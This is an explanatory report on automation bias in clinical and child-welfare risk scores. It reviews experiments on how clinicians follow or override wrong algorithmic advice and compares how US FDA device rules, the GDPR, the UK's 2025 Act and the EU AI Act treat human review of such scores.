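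The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to give them. When the nurse argued for an unsafe dose, doctors changed their minds only 5% of the time.

Several conditions favoured the doctors. They had committed themselves to a dose before seeing the advice, they had no time pressure, and the researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the system on current patients. The errors were also extreme. The researchers did not vary these conditions, so the results cannot show which mattered. Eye-tracking recordings from half of the doctors show that they looked longer at unsafe recommendations but did not go back to the chart or the monitor, which suggests that they recognised the unsafe doses from what they already knew.

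Stopping 29% of safe doses would be a problem in a system that rarely made mistakes. If 1 recommendation in 100 were unsafe and doctors behaved as they did here, fewer than 3 in 100 of the doses they stopped would be unsafe. Some refusals of doses classed as safe may still be reasonable, since nobody knows the ideal dose for a patient with sepsis.

### Child-welfare workers during a software fault

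A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave wrong risk scores to child-welfare hotline workers who were deciding whether to investigate real reports of abuse or neglect. From August 2016, workers saw a score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family, that estimated the risk of outcomes such as removal of the child from the home. If the predicted risk of removal was 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

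The fault made some database queries wrongly return zeros, which changed some families' scores. De-Arteaga and her colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made up to December 2017. Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly so. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, but only about 30% of the others. Among calls whose correct score should have made an investigation mandatory, workers were about equally likely to investigate at any displayed score, even one more than 12 points too low.

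The workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. They investigated 66% of all calls marked as mandatory and 57% of those marked as mandatory by mistake. They may have been reluctant to drop a call because they needed a supervisor's approval or because they feared leaving a child in danger.

Later decisions by social workers suggest that the hotline workers had good reasons to override the low scores. In the 11-to-15 band, social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

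De-Arteaga and colleagues think that access to other information helped. Workers heard the call and could look up the family's history in the county's records. The fault had corrupted some of the values that went into the score, but the records still held the correct ones. The workers had also done the job before the score existed, so they knew how to read a file without it, but staff hired later might not.

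A clinician who sees only a name and a score has no information that could show the score is wrong. A full chart may not help if it contains the same error. If a laboratory mixes up two blood samples, the wrong result raises the score and also appears in the chart, where it seems to confirm the score. A clinician is much more likely to catch a wrong score if she has information from another source, such as her own examination of the patient.

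The clinicians in both of Jabbour's studies had each patient's history and test results, but wrong predictions still misled them. In the 2025 study, they got only 62% of the decisions with wrong predictions right without the model, so these were hard cases in which the evidence did not plainly contradict the score. In Allegheny County, the fault often caused the score to leave out facts that a worker could look up. Reviewers may therefore be better at catching faulty data than a model's error on a difficult case.

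### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for a person to oversee an algorithm's individual decisions. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, a restriction an agency can avoid by adding a nominal human review. Others call for human discretion or for "meaningful" oversight, in which reviewers can disagree with the algorithm, understand it and weigh other information.

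Green argues that people usually cannot do what these policies require. They follow bad advice and reject good advice, and explanations can increase their trust in a wrong answer. In American courts, judges have often overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

Green also argues that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it makes matters worse, because the requirement reassures the public that a flawed tool is safe and shifts the blame for errors from the officials who chose the tool to the frontline workers who failed to correct it. He says that an agency should improve or abandon an algorithm that it would trust only with frequent overrides. Before an agency uses any algorithm in important decisions, he would require it to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that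 the planned oversight works, and to get approval after public review.

One reply is that some overrides reflect information the score misses. Green acknowledges the Allegheny County study. Patients whom doctors admitted despite a low HEART score also had more cardiac events than those sent home. But simulations of enrolment in the care-management programme suggest that doctors there corrected almost none of the score's bias.

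Another reply is that hospitals can design the review process and test it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the rating also came from language models, it might not warn a doctor about a mistake that all the models share.

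These replies count against assuming that review always fails, but they do not refute Green's proposal, which would allow oversight supported by evidence. In the 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians corrected many of the model's wrong decisions and changed a similar number of right ones to wrong ones. A hospital could not tell which effect was larger there merely by requiring a clinician's approval.

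### Time, explanations, order and training

The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong advice overturned pathologists' correct judgements at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it appeared to make the effect on performance more severe. *What's the Difference?* (2026) reports a study by Rosbach and colleagues of pathologists who made a wrong estimate and then saw the software make the same mistake. The agreement reinforced the error, but less so under time pressure. Neither result is strong evidence about reviewers who have only a second or two per case, which is too little time to form a judgement at all.

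The 2023 finding that explanations did not undo the harm of a biased model has held up fairly well, although the format of an explanation matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from a language model. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points over working alone. A diagnosis with little or no explanation raised it by 5.0 points and a list of five possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but neither was a clear improvement.

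When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the model 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 30.6% with the brief output and 80.0% with the list. These figures offer little support for the researchers' conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors. The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, which explains part of the advantage of that format, though the advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

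Citations may make wrong advice more persuasive. In the study of 46 doctors, those who had answered correctly resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when it had no supporting citation and 35% of the time when it had one. Citations also made doctors more likely to adopt correct advice.

Judging a case before seeing the software's output does not by itself prevent automation bias. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), people reading X-rays answered once before seeing the software's answer and again afterwards. Wrong feedback lowered their accuracy by 4.8 points and students' accuracy by 9.6 points.

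Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), compared the two orders with 70 doctors, without planting errors. Doctors scored 85% when the model went first and 82% when the doctors went first, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups beat the 75% that doctors scored without the model. The model was less useful as a second opinion if it had already seen the doctor's diagnoses, because they could sway it. In a sample of cases, its supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, but 3% when the model had.

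In Jabbour's 2025 study, the software withheld predictions that were mostly wrong, and clinicians were told to decide for themselves. Their accuracy was 55%, compared with 50% when they saw those predictions and 62% when they had no model. But they failed to give a needed treatment 42% of the time, compared with 31% without the model. They may have taken the missing score as a sign that the patient did not have the disease, even though they had been told otherwise.

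**Training and experience.** Doctors who took the 20-hour course in Pakistan were still misled by wrong advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped. In Jabbour's 2025 study, wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 10 points among physicians and 18 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose training is shorter. Dratsch and colleagues found a larger difference by experience in an earlier experiment, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong instead of right, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

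## US device law: software a clinician can check for herself

In the United States, software that recommends a treatment can avoid regulation as a medical device if a clinician can check the basis for the recommendation. Congress created this exemption in December 2016, when the 21st Century Cures Act amended the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA can require a developer to obtain clearance or approval before selling a device, but not before selling software that falls outside the definition of a device. Health Data Management's *21st Century Cures Act clarifies FDA regulation of software* reported the reasoning as the bill went to the Senate, which was that if a physician can double-check the basis for any recommendation, the software only supports her in her practice.

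The experiments on wrong scores give some reason to doubt this, since many clinicians followed wrong predictions even when they could see the patient's history and test results. But the exemption depends on what the developer designed the software to let clinicians do, not on whether they catch errors.

### The four criteria

Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Act, which appears in *Title 21* of the U.S. Code, excludes a software function from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria:

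1. Inputs: it does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Information: its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. Recommendation: its purpose is to support a health care professional, or give her recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
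4. Review: its purpose is to enable her to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the developer does not intend her to rely primarily on them when she decides about an individual patient.

The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that binds neither the agency nor developers. Under the input criterion, for example, one blood glucose result is medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern. Software that looks for signs of deterioration in hourly pulse and oxygen measurements also analyses a pattern, so it is a device. The ward alerts at Kaiser and RWJBarnabas closely resemble that example.

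### Risk scores and single recommendations

In its earlier guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), the FDA read the recommendation criterion narrowly. Software had to offer a list of options to meet it, because a clinician who sees only one answer is more likely to accept it without considering other information. The FDA treated a risk score for a specific disease as a single answer, so even a simple heart-risk calculator was a device.

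Developers and their lawyers objected. *The Incredible Shrinking Exemption* (Baumhardt, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) argued that the guidance would significantly narrow the exemption Congress had written. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the guidance seemed to require developers to provide a list of options for every situation, even where only one was clinically appropriate.

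The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January.

| Subject | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score for a specific disease | Fails the recommendation criterion | The FDA deleted this statement and lists some scores it does not intend to regulate |
| Single recommendation | Fails the recommendation criterion | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
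| Time-critical decisions | Fail the recommendation and review criteria | Fail the review criterion, though some examples still cite both |
| Description of the algorithm | Summary of its logic or methods | Summary of the "general approach", which could include the logic or methods |

The FDA calls its new policy on single recommendations "enforcement discretion." Such software is still legally a device, but the agency does not intend to apply the rules to it. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA could later withdraw this discretion, and more easily than it could reverse a broader reading of the criterion.

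The scores that benefit include one that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and BNP, a blood test used to detect heart failure. Another estimates the risk of death or complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the FDA has not said risk scores are always acceptable.

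The policy is awkward to apply to risk scores because a risk is not a treatment option. A 12% risk of a heart attack may be compatible with prescribing a statin, recommending exercise or doing nothing for now. The FDA does not explain how to decide whether only one option is clinically appropriate, so developers have to compare their products with its examples.

### A heart attack in the next 24 hours

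If the cardiovascular software used the same inputs to predict an event within 24 hours, it would be a device that the FDA intends to regulate. The agency reasons that a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that urgency increases automation bias.

Cooley objects that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with only one paper, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004. There is now much better evidence that clinicians show this bias, but experiments on time pressure had mixed results, so the claim that urgency makes the bias worse is less well supported. The rule can be justified without that claim, because a clinician who has no time to read the explanation cannot review it, however sceptical she is.

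In 2022, the FDA listed time-critical use under both the recommendation criterion and the review criterion. In 2026, it removed most of the references under the recommendation criterion. Lawyers have described this as moving time-critical use to the review criterion, although it was already there. The National Law Review noted that one reference remained under the recommendation criterion in the 6 January version, possibly by oversight, and the FDA removed it in the 29 January reissue.

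Covington concludes that the FDA's overall approach to urgent software has not changed. But it still matters which criterion contains the rule, because the new enforcement discretion covers software that fails only the recommendation criterion. Urgent software also fails the review criterion, so it is not covered.

The FDA does not define "time-critical". Its examples treat a risk score that predicts 24 hours ahead as time-critical and one that predicts 90 days ahead as not. Cleveland Clinic's clot score, which predicts 14 days ahead, falls between them. The prediction period is also an imperfect guide to how much time the clinician has. A doctor admitting a patient may have to decide about a blood thinner that day, whatever period the score covers. Kaiser's remote nurses have time to read the chart even though their alerts concern the next 12 hours.

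In another of the FDA's examples, software that recommends a course of care for chronic back pain can benefit from enforcement discretion, but the same kind of software for back pain after an injury cannot, because the patient may need immediate treatment.

### What the software has to disclose

To meet the review criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- its purpose, the clinicians it is for and the patients it covers
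- the data it needs, why they are relevant, how to obtain them and what quality they must have
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the algorithm, including the data and the results of validation studies
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs.

The last item could prevent some errors. A warning about unexpected inputs might have alerted Allegheny County's hotline workers that some families' scores were based on false zeros, if the software could tell false zeros from real ones.

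In 2026 the FDA also advised developers to avoid information overload by putting the most relevant facts first. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome the lighter requirements, because the 2022 version seemed almost impossible to meet without revealing proprietary information. But a clinician who gets only a general description may be unable to work out why a particular patient's score is high.

Whether software is a device can depend on what its developer discloses to the clinician. One of the FDA's examples is an algorithm that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and the decision is not urgent. It is still a device because the developer does not tell the clinician exactly which information it uses, whether the training and validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced the result. If the developer supplied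 those details, the same algorithm could qualify for the exemption.

### Three invented tools

Suppose a developer sells three products. The first calculates a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack from her age, smoking status, blood pressure and cholesterol, and shows the published equation it uses. The second analyzes hourly vital signs and laboratory results on a hospital ward and displays "high risk of sepsis" without showing the basis for the warning. The third calculates the risk of a blood clot and automatically orders heparin for every patient above a threshold.

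| Criterion | Heart-risk calculator | Opaque sepsis alert | Automatic heparin orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and information | Meets both | Probably fails both, because hourly readings form a pattern | Meets both if it uses ordinary facts from the record |
| Recommendation | Unclear, but the FDA does not intend to regulate a similar score | Fails, because it gives a specific diagnostic output | Fails, because it replaces the doctor's judgement |
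| Review | Meets it if the disclosures are adequate | Fails, because the decision is urgent and the basis is hidden | Fails, because no clinician reviews the order first |
| Likely result | The FDA leaves it alone | Device | Device |

The FDA regulates sepsis-alert software as a device, even if the software gives the clinician reasons for its alerts, because the decision is urgent.

The third product would be harder to classify if it only preselected the heparin order and left the doctor to confirm it. The FDA says it considers the level of automation, and it exempts sets of orders from which a clinician chooses, but it gives no example of an order already selected for her. Enforcement discretion would be hard to claim because both giving and withholding heparin are reasonable for many patients near the threshold.

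Device status doesn't keep a product off the market or guarantee strong evidence that it helps patients. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), the FDA had authorised more than 1,450 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, and randomised trials supported fewer than 2% of them.

### Review that is possible but rarely happens

The exemption depends on the software's intended use and design, so it can cover a tool that clinicians seldom check. Suppose two hospitals buy the heart-risk calculator. Doctors at the first compare the inputs with the patient's record and often depart from the result. Doctors at the second open the explanation for 2 scores in 100 and prescribe whenever the number is red. The calculator has the same legal status at both hospitals, although the score informs decisions at the first and effectively determines them at the second.

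The FDA says developers may sometimes need usability testing to show that they meet the review criterion. Such a test could show whether clinicians understand the explanation when they read it, but not whether they will still read it after six months on a busy ward.

The opposite mismatch also occurs. Kaiser's nurses read the chart before calling anyone, which is more review than many exempt tools will get, yet the alerts they receive resemble the FDA's examples of devices.

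Focusing on design is practical because a developer has to know whether a product needs clearance before selling it, and cannot control how each hospital will use it. If legal status depended on doctors' behaviour, the same software could be a device in one hospital and exempt in another.

Under Title 21, the FDA can bring exempt decision support software back under regulation if it finds that using the software would be "reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". The agency must publish its evidence, allow at least 30 days for comment, and consider both the setting and whether clinicians have a reasonable opportunity to review the recommendation. Hospital logs showing that doctors have only seconds per case would be relevant, but the FDA would first have to obtain them.

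### Scores that need no review to be exempt

A separate exemption in the same statute covers administrative software and has no review criterion. It includes software for "population health management", for determining eligibility for health benefits, and for analysing past claims "to predict future utilization or cost-effectiveness". Optum's cost-prediction model closely fits this description. UnitedHealth could also argue that the exemption covers nH Predict, since the company says it uses the predictions to plan discharges and schedule coverage reviews.

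The FDA cannot use its power to bring exempt software back under regulation for this administrative category, although it keeps its authority over software that meets the criteria for the highest-risk class of devices. Device law therefore emphasizes clinical review least for some of the scores that affect whether patients get care.

### The dispute over the lighter rule

Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said the 2026 changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". He also said they would give companies and investors more predictability, according to Fierce Healthcare's *FDA paves way for more consumer wearables to hit the market*. The article quotes Rene Quashie of the Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, who expects the guidance to help hospitals treat patients better.

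*The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026), an opinion article in RealClearHealth, argues from access to care. More than 40 million Americans live in rural areas with a shortage of primary care, and clinical AI could give a small-town clinic something like a specialist's support. This is a serious argument for software that works, but a weaker one for skipping evaluation, because a clinic with no specialist is also less likely to have anyone who would notice a bad recommendation.

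Gonzalez and Newberger welcome much of the new guidance but ask whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety. They warn that risk scores may endanger patients if developers have not properly validated them. The FDA also made the changes without first asking for public comment, which they call unusual for revisions of this size.

Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, argue that explainable, traceable outputs are not enough. Researchers also need to find out how much information to give clinicians, when, and in what form, because clinicians can miss a problem if they get too little information or too much. They want trials that follow doctors' real decisions and patients' outcomes. The experiments with radiologists support their point about form, because wrong advice misled far more of them when it came as a list of five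 diagnoses. That result also casts doubt on the FDA's 2022 assumption that a list of options protects clinicians better than a single answer.

Enforcement may matter as much as the wording of the rules. According to *Bridging the gap*, a viewpoint in *The Lancet Digital Health*, health systems know that some of the decision support they use falls under FDA oversight, but ambiguous rules and light enforcement let existing practice continue. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres build and use themselves. He thinks the government should neither regulate these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated.

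In January 2026 Makary also promised a new regulatory framework for AI, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Adapts with the Times on Digital Health* (2026). He has since resigned. Federal officials have been considering rules for devices that use generative AI. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the government's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. The current exemption, which covers software because a doctor can check it, offers little guidance on software designed to work without a doctor.

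## European and UK law: decisions without meaningful human involvement

Data-protection law in the European Union and the United Kingdom restricts decisions about people that are made without meaningful human involvement. It applies to each decision about each person, whereas American device law depends mainly on how a developer designs its software. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. The UK kept its own version when it left the EU, and Parliament rewrote the relevant article in 2025.

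### Article 22 and health data

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has the final word on what that means. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) in Case C‑634/21* (2023), known as SCHUFA, sets out three conditions, and the article applies only if all of them hold:

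1. There is a decision, which can include any measure that affects the person.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as her health.
3. The decision has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way.

Ending payment for someone's nursing care or refusing them a place in a treatment programme would almost certainly be significant enough, but an appointment reminder probably would not. The Court treats the article as a prohibition, so an organisation can breach it even if the person never objects.

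Nominal human review does not exempt a decision from Article 22. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, quotes European regulators' guidelines, which require the reviewer's involvement to be more than "a token gesture" and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The article allows a solely automated decision in three situations: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has given explicit consent. The person must then at least be able to have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

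If a solely automated decision uses health data, one of the three exceptions must apply, and the organisation must also have either the patient's explicit consent to that use or a law that permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Hospitals normally rely on a different GDPR provision, which lets them use health data to provide care, but that provision isn't enough for a solely automated decision. An unconscious patient cannot consent, so an emergency department that wanted software to decide alone would need a law that permits it.

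Human review can therefore keep a decision outside Article 22 if it happens before the decision takes effect. It is also a safeguard for someone who wants to challenge an automated decision afterwards, but this is of little use to a patient who needed treatment urgently.

### SCHUFA: a score that counts as the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores and sends them to banks and other businesses. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a bank refused a loan to a woman whom the Court calls OQ. When she asked how it had scored her, SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the inputs and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

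The Court rejected that defence. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases.

The Court considered the banks' reliance on the score only when it asked whether the score significantly affected people. The processing counted as solely automated because SCHUFA calculated the score by machine, so the Court did not examine how carefully bank staff read the applications.

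The court's main policy reason was to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring under the rules on automated decisions, and the bank generally could not explain it because it lacks the information.

### Applying SCHUFA to a hospital

The Court decided a case about credit, so the following example applies its reasoning but is not a holding. Suppose a supplier collects patients' records, calculates how likely each patient is to benefit from a scarce rehabilitation programme, and sends the scores to a hospital. The hospital's doctors award the places, but they turn away 97% of patients who score below the supplier's threshold.

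The Court interprets "decision" broadly enough to include a score. The supplier evaluates patients' health automatically, and losing the programme affects them significantly. On this reasoning, the supplier itself would have made a solely automated decision about each rejected patient. It would need one of the exceptions and a sufficient ground for using health data, and it could not avoid these requirements by arguing that the doctors chose.

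The argument is weaker if the supplier only processes data on the hospital's instructions, as many software companies do. The hospital is then legally responsible for both the score and its use, and can require the supplier to provide the information a patient needs. Because this leaves no gap in the patient's protection, a court might focus on what the doctors did.

Doctors may also agree with a score without relying on it. Mondaq's *With reference to the judgment of the Court of Justice* points out that what "draws strongly" means in practice is an open question. The jump test could help answer it, because a jump in the treatment rate at the threshold, like the one at the invented Southside hospital, would be hard to explain unless doctors were relying strongly on the score.

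### The right to an explanation

In February 2025 the Court ruled on how much an organisation has to explain. The case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), its press release on the judgment, gives the main points:

- The organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how.
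- Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it.
- It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.
- An organisation that claims a trade secret must show the material to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot exclude such material as a general rule.

For the rehabilitation programme, a useful explanation to a patient might include her score of 16, the threshold of 20, the fact that her two recent falls lowered her score most, and the score of 21 she would have had with only one fall. This would help her much more than a list of twelve inputs, because she could check whether the second fall happened.

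A patient's right to information about the score is tied to automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. A hospital that says its doctors decide can therefore argue that it owes the patient less information, but the patient may need that information to prove that the score determined the decision.

### The UK's 2025 Act

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depended on profiling. Ministers can make regulations defining particular kinds of involvement as meaningful or not, so a future government could loosen or tighten the test without a new Act.

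The Act also removes most of the old prohibition on solely automated decisions. An organisation that uses no health or other sensitive data can now make such decisions on almost any lawful basis, provided it tells people about them, lets people respond and contest the result, and provides human intervention if they ask.

Hospitals gain very little from this change, because nearly every clinical risk score uses health data, for which the restrictions remain much as they were. Shoosmiths suggests that the safest course for organisations using sensitive data may be to involve a person meaningfully before the decision. That is good advice if it leads to real review, but it also gives hospitals a reason to add a nominal review. Green raised this objection to laws that restrict only "solely" automated decisions.

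The new articles were not yet in force on 1 January 2026, but Shoosmiths expected them to take effect early that year. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, has since treated Article 22A as current law. It has also consulted on new guidance about automated decisions.

### Sign-offs that fail the test

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes nominal review in recruitment. Most employers who used software to score job applicants said it only supported their managers' decisions, but the evidence indicated that many of the decisions were solely automated.

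In one of the ICO's case studies, software marks each applicant red, amber or green, and a manager can open every applicant's answers. She has been trained to review them all, but she reads the green applications first, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that she has rubber-stamped the red rejections, which makes them solely automated decisions. Her decisions about the applicants she considered properly are not solely automated, even though she used the same software.

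The ICO looks for meaningful involvement in each person's case. This matters in health care because patients with low scores usually go unexamined. If such a patient loses access to a treatment as a result, the ICO's reasoning suggests that the decision may be solely automated.

The ICO also says that experts who help design or configure a scoring model are not meaningfully involved in the later decisions, because their work ends before anyone applies the model to a real person. Both points are relevant to the UK's liver scheme, in which committees set the ranking rule and a surgeon considers each offer, but no clinician reviews the ranking of a patient who gets no offer. The ICO's recruitment work does not address whether the scheme would need an exception or whether it has one.

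### The Dutch regulator's draft criteria

The Dutch data-protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), gives a more detailed account of what reviewers need in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). The document is a consultation draft from March 2025, so it reflects one regulator's thinking at the time and does not bind hospitals. The AP says it is not a checklist. The last column of the table applies the criteria to health care.

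| Subject | What the AP's draft looks for | A possible warning sign in a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The reviewer can consider facts the algorithm does not use, and correct its data | A doctor sees only a name and a score |
| Competence | She broadly understands how the algorithm works and could decide without it | New nurses have never done triage without the software |
| Authority | She may overrule the result, and does so when necessary | Disagreeing requires a supervisor's permission |
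| Workload | She has enough time for a decision of this importance | Doctors must clear a fixed number of cases a day |
| Screen design | The display is clear and as neutral as possible | A patient's risk appears as a red number with no explanation |
| Testing | The organisation counts overrides and checks whether reviewers catch deliberate errors | The hospital audits only the overrides |

The AP sets no minimum time for a review, because the time needed depends on the decision. It also recognises that a medical specialist may not be able to master an algorithm's technical side, and suggests pairing her with colleagues who can.

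Formal authority to override a score may have little effect if staff fear the consequences of using it. The AP describes Polish employment offices where a handbook told staff that the system recorded every change they made. A trainer also warned them that they would have to explain corrections to the ministry, and they rarely made any. A hospital that logs overrides to check whether doctors are reviewing scores could discourage overrides in the same way, especially if doctors have to give reasons only when they disagree with a score.

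The draft also suggests adding randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select to the cases that reviewers see. In a care-management programme, this would put some low-scoring patients in front of a doctor, who might notice illnesses the score had missed. Because not every low-scoring patient would get a review, this would do more to improve the score than to satisfy the ICO.

An Austrian court considered similar evidence in 2025. According to Shoosmiths, the factors that counted against calling a decision solely automated included training staff to make independent assessments, routinely checking results, keeping records and discussing the outcome with the person concerned.

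### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems whether or not a person makes the final decision. Under Article 14, the developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them.

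The US exempts reviewable software from device regulation, whereas the EU requires human oversight for any high-risk system on the market. But Article 14 of the AI Act does not require someone to approve each result. A hospital could comply with it and still breach the GDPR if its doctors never used their power to disagree with the system.

Risk scores in health care can become high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is by having a use listed in Annex III, such as emergency patient triage. Software like TriageGO would be covered if a company sold it in Europe, even though the nurse chooses the final triage level. The Act exempts some listed systems that do not materially influence decisions, but it does not exempt systems that profile people, which includes estimating a patient's risk from her data. Annex III also lists systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential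 services, including health care.

The second way an AI system can be high-risk is through product-safety law. It qualifies if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it. European device law requires this assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so many ward alerts and treatment scores would qualify.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that developers need were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* give the dates.

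| High-risk systems | Original date | Date as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before the relevant date generally do not have to meet the new requirements until their design changes significantly. Cooley gives a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which could affect public hospitals. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published the standard on quality management and were still working on the rest.

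Article 86 of the EU AI Act will give people a right to an explanation when a decision harms them and the organisation relied on a high-risk system from Annex III to make it. It covers decisions that a person made with the system's help, so it could apply to patients whom the GDPR's right leaves out. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* reports that the amending regulation postponed part of the Act. Article 86 is not in that part, but the rules on which systems are high-risk are, so Article 86 will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

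Medical devices may never come fully under these rules. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would amend device law and the AI Act together. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports that the proposal would move devices from Section A to Section B of the Act's product list. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* has already made this change for machinery. The full high-risk rules no longer apply to machines directly, and the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into machinery law.

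Parliament's health committee largely kept the Commission's proposal for devices, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) reports that the German testing association TÜV-Verband was still warning against the proposal in September 2026. Its members test products for safety, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. If the proposal passes, patients' protection will depend on whether device law gains an equivalent oversight duty. Emergency triage would stay on the Annex III list unless lawmakers changed that too.

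### A doctor who follows the score 99% of the time

Suppose a score recommends patients for a specialist clinic, and a doctor with full authority to override it follows it in 990 of 1,000 cases. Neither EU nor UK law sets a minimum override rate for her involvement to count as meaningful.

The ICO's test is whether the doctor considers each case and can change the result. A doctor who reads every chart passes even if she agrees with the score in 990 of 1,000 cases, but one who approves the list unread fails. The AP treats the number of overrides as a starting point for further investigation. SCHUFA is harder to apply, because 99% agreement fits the phrase "almost all cases". Read literally, it could make a score the decision even where a conscientious doctor reviews every patient and the score is simply very accurate. Doctors would then have a reason to disagree occasionally for appearances.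 A better reading is that a clinic draws strongly on a score when the score changes what happens to patients, which agreement alone does not establish.

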